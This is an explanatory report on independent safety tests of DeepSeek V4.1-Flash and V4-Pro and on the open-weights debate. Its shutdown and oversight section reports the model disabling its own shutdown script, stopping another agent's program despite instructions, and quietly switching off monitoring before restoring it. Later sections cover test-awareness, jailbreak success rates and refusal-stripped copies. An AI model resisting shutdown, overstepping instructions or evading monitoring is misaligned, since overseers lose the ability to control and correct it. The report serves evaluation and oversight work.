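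The right score is 6 if the test is meant to measure particular hacking skills. A score of 11 better reflects the danger, since an attacker wouldn't care whether the testers had planned a route, unless the unexpected routes existed only because of mistakes in setting up the test. The model didn't break into any of the four targets that lacked the vulnerability, which makes it less likely that Enclave's scoring gave credit for failed attacks.

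### Shutdown and human oversight

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran the main outside safety tests of the October version, a set of 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools.

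The most widely reported result is that the model sometimes disabled its own shutdown script in tests. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) describes how the model worked on mathematics questions in a simulated Linux computer, where it could edit the script that was supposed to end its session. It disabled the script in 39% of tests when it was warned only that shutdown was imminent, and in about 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

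Blanco argues that the model resists shutdown when it has an unfinished task and hasn't been told whether the task or the shutdown matters more, and that it isn't rejecting shutdown itself, because it almost always obeys a clear order. This reading of the two figures is plausible, and it suggests that a standing instruction to allow shutdown would be a simple precaution. However, a 2% failure rate would still mean 20 failures in 1,000 shutdowns, so putting the shutdown control somewhere the agent can't edit it is safer.

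In other tests, the model didn't always follow clear instructions. During one long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Blanco also reports that the model changed a setting to avoid monitoring and later changed it back. Someone who inspected only the final state of the computer would have missed the change, so operators need a record of what the agent does during the task.

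These problems may not be unique to DeepSeek. Blanco writes that Fangcun's results for the October version were close to those for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Some of Fangcun's 34 results may partly describe the September version of the model. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API from October 4 to 25 and says it had no special access, but the API didn't offer the October version until October 17. Any tests in the first 13 days must therefore have used older models, though Fangcun may have run those tests only for comparison.

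### When the model suspects a test

Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being evaluated. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, used another AI model to read V4.1-Flash's reasoning in 660 attempts at hazardous tasks. It found that V4.1-Flash suspected a test in 39% of them. The figure was similar with a revised prompt (42%) and with a different AI model as the reader (40%). *SayDo* lists the model only as "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash", which could mean either version.

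The model also suspected a test in 31% of 660 harmless attempts, so the hazards alone don't explain its suspicion. The rate varied with the situation, from 9% to 61% across six groups of hazardous attempts.

This makes safety results harder to interpret. A model that suspects a test may behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use, so the results could understate the problem. But it may also treat the test as a puzzle in which disabling a shutdown script harms nobody, in which case the 39% figure would overstate it. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the attempts in which the model voiced suspicion with those in which it didn't, though a model can suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning.

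### Evaluations of V4-Pro

The broadest recent safety evaluation of a DeepSeek model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers the August release of V4-Pro. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia AI says that DeepSeek couldn't revise or veto the findings and that payment didn't depend on them. Concordia AI tested the model through the API, with and without additional guardrails, for risks involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

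| Test of V4-Pro-0813 | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewriting a shutdown script, without guardrails | 40% of relevant cases |
| Rewriting a shutdown script, with guardrails | 12% of relevant cases |
| Loss of safety performance under adaptive jailbreaks | About 40 to 65 points out of 100 |
| Improvement from guardrails against such attacks | 18.2 to 47.3 points |

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and an adaptive jailbreak changes based on the model's answers. The results show that V4-Pro's safety depends heavily on who runs it. A company that offers the model through its own service can add guardrails, but someone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

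Concordia AI found V4-Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of the strongest open and closed models in all five areas it tested. V4-Pro could help a user find and exploit vulnerabilities but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. These findings may not apply to V4.1-Flash, because the September version scored almost three times as high as V4-Pro on ExploitGym, and the October version may be even more capable.

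In May, the research group FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that attackers with little skill got past V4-Pro's safeguards in 98–100% of attempts in every area it tested, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Concordia AI found that safety had improved substantially between the April and August versions, though adaptive attacks still often worked.

Neither NIST's CAISI nor the UK's AI Security Institute appears to have published an evaluation of V4.1-Flash. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the source of the estimate that V4 was eight months behind, compared general capabilities using the April version. Digital Today reports that CAISI placed that version at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. In July, the two institutes jointly examined a Chinese rival in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's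 Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### Copies that no longer refuse

V4.1-Flash refuses most plainly harmful requests, but others have already published copies with this behavior removed. The evidence comes from a break-in at Prime Intellect, which hosts open models. An intruder replaced the weights in one of its V4.1-Flash deployments with such a copy for just over two days in November. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* compares the copy with the model it replaced, but doesn't specify whether that model was the September or the October version.

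| Set of harmful requests | Refused by the original | Refused by the modified copy |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The modified copy did just as well as the original on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and on τ-bench, a test of agents, so removing the refusals caused no loss of ability that these two tests could detect. The original's high refusal rates don't show that it resists jailbreaks, since a model can refuse a direct request and still comply with a cleverly worded one.

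The notice describes an attack on a company that ran the model and does not suggest that V4.1-Flash carried it out. It also shows a risk for customers of hosting companies, because the weights behind the endpoint changed while its name stayed the same. Prime Intellect advised customers who relied on refusals to review the outputs from those two days.

### The dispute over open weights

The main argument against releasing capable models' weights is that attackers could misuse them. This applies to models from any country. Concordia AI warns that V4-Pro's weak protection against jailbreaks is especially risky when people run the open weights without external guardrails. The modified copies of V4.1-Flash show that users can also remove the safeguards built into the weights. Neither Concordia AI nor Prime Intellect reports that anyone has used the October version in an attack.

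One argument for open weights is that outsiders can inspect the model. CAISI ran V4-Pro's weights on its own cloud servers, so it knew which model it was testing and didn't have to send its questions to DeepSeek. Fangcun used the public API, where the model changed partway through testing. Researchers with the weights can also look inside the model, as in the experiments that emptied V4.1-Flash's Engram tables. But inspection is limited because DeepSeek hasn't released the training data, and nobody can yet work out everything a model might do from its weights.

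Another benefit is privacy. A hospital or law firm that runs the weights on its own servers doesn't have to send any text to DeepSeek. This protects its data but wouldn't protect the organization from any harmful behavior that training put into the weights, whether by accident or on purpose.

Open weights also increase competition. Many hosting companies offer the October version, and at least one charges less than DeepSeek. If DeepSeek raised its prices or withdrew the model, customers could move to another host and keep the same weights, which makes them less dependent on DeepSeek than users of a closed model are on its developer.

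The ability to find and exploit security flaws helps both defenders and attackers. Enclave's test suggests that a small company could afford to have V4.1-Flash attack its systems, and could then fix the flaws the model finds. Security testers may want a copy that doesn't refuse, because a request to demonstrate an attack looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or a criminal. But defenders benefit only if they fix the flaws before someone exploits them, and many organizations are slow to install fixes.

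Much of the disagreement is about how much open weights add to what attackers can already get. On ExploitGym, the closed GPT-5.6 Sol was much more capable than V4.1-Flash, so an attacker who got past Sol's safeguards would gain more. But a closed model's developer can watch for abuse, block accounts and improve the safeguards. DeepSeek can do this only on its own service, and it can't fix or recall copies that other people have downloaded.

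For that reason, the timing of a release matters more for open weights than for an API. DeepSeek put the October version on its API and published the weights on the same day, so outsiders had no time to test the new model before the release became irreversible. Delaying the weights by a few weeks would have let Fangcun and others report problems first, though researchers and private users would have had to wait.
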